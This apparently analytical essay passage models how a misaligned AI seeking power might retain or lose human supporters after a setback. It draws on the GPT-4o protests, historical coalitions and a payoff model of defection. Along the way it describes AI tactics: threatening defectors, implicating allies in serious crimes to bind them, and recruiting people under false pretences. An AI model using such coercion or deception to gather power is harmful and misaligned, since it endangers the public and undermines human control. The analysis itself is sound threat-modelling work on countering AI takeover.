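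These people wanted GPT-4o because they liked it or had built their work around it, not because they saw it as the expected winner. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and one user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Bad news about GPT-4o's prospects started the protests, so in this case a setback led supporters to speak up instead of driving them away.

GPT-4o's users were customers, many of them paying, who asked a company to restore a product. This wasn't defection either, because GPT-4o wasn't fighting anyone for power and its users had no human side to betray. Missing a chatbot is also very different from helping one overthrow a government.

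The numbers are weak evidence of how common such attachment is. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all run by people who cared enough to use the hashtag, and nearly 60% of the posts contained none of the themes that Lai coded. She also points out that people may exaggerate their grief in public. Still, the protests make it plausible that a misaligned AI with a likeable personality would keep some supporters even after a defeat.

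Such supporters might be attached to one particular version of the AI. Lai describes Banks's research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved as if it had died. After the loss of a data centre, supporters who responded like the first group might transfer their loyalty to any surviving copy, while those who responded like the second might feel that there was nobody left to be loyal to.

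Groups that used the AI against an enemy of their own might leave when the war looked lost and return if it looked winnable, as the city-states that fought beside Cortés did. A setback could easily drive them away, but a government shouldn't count on their staying away unless it also dealt with the quarrel that had led them to the AI.

Some people don't know whom they are serving. Shulman thinks that an AI could hire people under false pretences, and the followers of Forethought's imagined coup leader would be in a similar position. They haven't knowingly sided with an AI, so their leaving wouldn't fully count as a reversal. Many of them would presumably leave if they learned the truth, whether or not the AI was winning, so proof of who was giving the orders could matter more to them than any defeat.

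Nobody knows what mix of motives an AI's knowing allies would have. If most were governments and officials who had made a bargain with it, a public failure should bring many of them back to the human side. Allies who mainly loved the AI would be much harder to win back, but fewer of them might have armies or power stations to offer.

### What it would cost to come back

A simple calculation shows how the AI's trustworthiness and the government's leniency affect an opportunist's decision. Let P be the AI's chance of winning and k the chance that it would keep its promise if it won. A supporter who stays gets 1 if both happen and nothing otherwise. One who goes back gets nothing if the AI wins. If people win, he gets 1 − d, where d is his punishment for having helped the AI. Staying is better when

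Pk > (1 − P)(1 − d),

which rearranges to

P > (1 − d)/(k + 1 − d).

The table gives the chance of victory below which he would leave.

| Chance that the AI keeps its promise | Harsh treatment (d = 0.8) | Lenient treatment (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 44% |
| 50% | 29% | 62% |
| 25% | 44% | 76% |

Suppose he puts the chance of the AI keeping its promise at 50 per cent, and a setback lowers its chance of winning from 70 to 50 per cent. He stays if he expects harsh treatment from his own government, because the AI's chance of winning is still well above the 29 per cent threshold, but he leaves if he expects lenient treatment.

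The AI can respond with a threat. If it could make anyone who left lose a further 0.3, whoever won, the break-even point in the lenient case would fall from 62 per cent to (0.8 − 0.3)/1.3, or about 38 per cent, and he would stay after all. To win him back, the government would have to weaken the threat, for example by protecting him or by letting him confess before the AI could expose him.

The numbers are invented, and real supporters would have to guess all of them. The calculation also leaves out how his departure affects anyone else. But it shows that distrust of the AI and leniency at home both raise the break-even point, and that a government can influence both before any setback occurs.

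Leniency gives people less to fear from joining, because they know they can come back with little penalty. Governments can limit this by attaching conditions, as the Chieu Hoi programme did. A pardon that excluded anyone captured, or anyone who joined after a certain date, would reward early returns without promising forgiveness to everyone.

Any likely pardon would exclude some supporters. An official who had helped an AI kill thousands of people could hardly expect a light sentence. For him d is close to 1, so he would do better to stay even if the AI had very little chance of winning. An AI that wanted to keep its allies from defecting would therefore have a reason to involve them in serious crimes early on.

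### How much the AI would need people

Losing its human allies would seriously harm an AI only if it depended on them. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power after widespread discontent, because the soldiers found they couldn't run a country whose people wouldn't cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by doing the work of those who refuse. Forethought makes the same point about strikes and civil disobedience, and adds that a coup leader could eventually replace even loyal supporters with AI systems.

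Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives South Korea in 2024 as an example of the protection that could disappear. It says commanders who refused orders probably prevented something worse. The Seoul court's findings suggest that soldiers and lower-ranking officers deserve most of the credit. If anything, that strengthens the concern about automation, because an army would probably replace its ordinary soldiers with machines before it replaced its generals.

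If people contribute almost nothing to an AI's strength, some supporters might still leave after a setback because they individually doubt its prospects, but there would be no cascade, and losing them all would barely weaken the AI. If it needs people to run its power stations and guard its buildings, each departure weakens it and makes the next more likely. Supporters the AI needs may be slower to start leaving, for the reasons that the models of hysteresis describe, but their departure could decide the contest.

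Allies who wait to see who wins may also be more useful to an AI than they were to Napoleon, who needed men to fight. Davidson thinks that a coup leader might succeed if 10 per cent of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. If an AI likewise needed most people only to stay out of the way, an official who hedged after a setback would still give it much of what it needed. Widespread hedging could then look like the start of a reversal but make little difference.

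An AI's need for people also affects what it will pay them. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, meaning what it would have had with no deal. If ten countries could each provide an AI with a server farm, any country that asked for a share of the winnings would lose the contract to another that asked for slightly less, until the price fell to almost nothing. Countries in this position would have little to lose by leaving after a setback.

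But if nine of the ten countries left, the tenth could ask for a lot in return for staying. Tlaxcala may have won better terms from Cortés this way after his first defeat, and Christia's argument about civil wars implies that a weakened side can attract partners because it has to offer them more. The first departures could therefore give those who remain a reason to stay. This should slow a reversal most when a few supporters could supply everything the AI needed. It wouldn't help if the AI needed all ten farms to survive, or if the tenth country doubted that the AI would keep such a generous promise once it recovered.

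Timing probably matters most. Shulman notes that people could physically destroy an AI's servers until the AI either had infrastructure that worked without humans or controlled human society. Until then, it would need people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and build whatever came next, and the technicians at a single site might be able to cripple it by walking out. If robots had taken over those jobs a year later, a walkout would no longer stop the servers.
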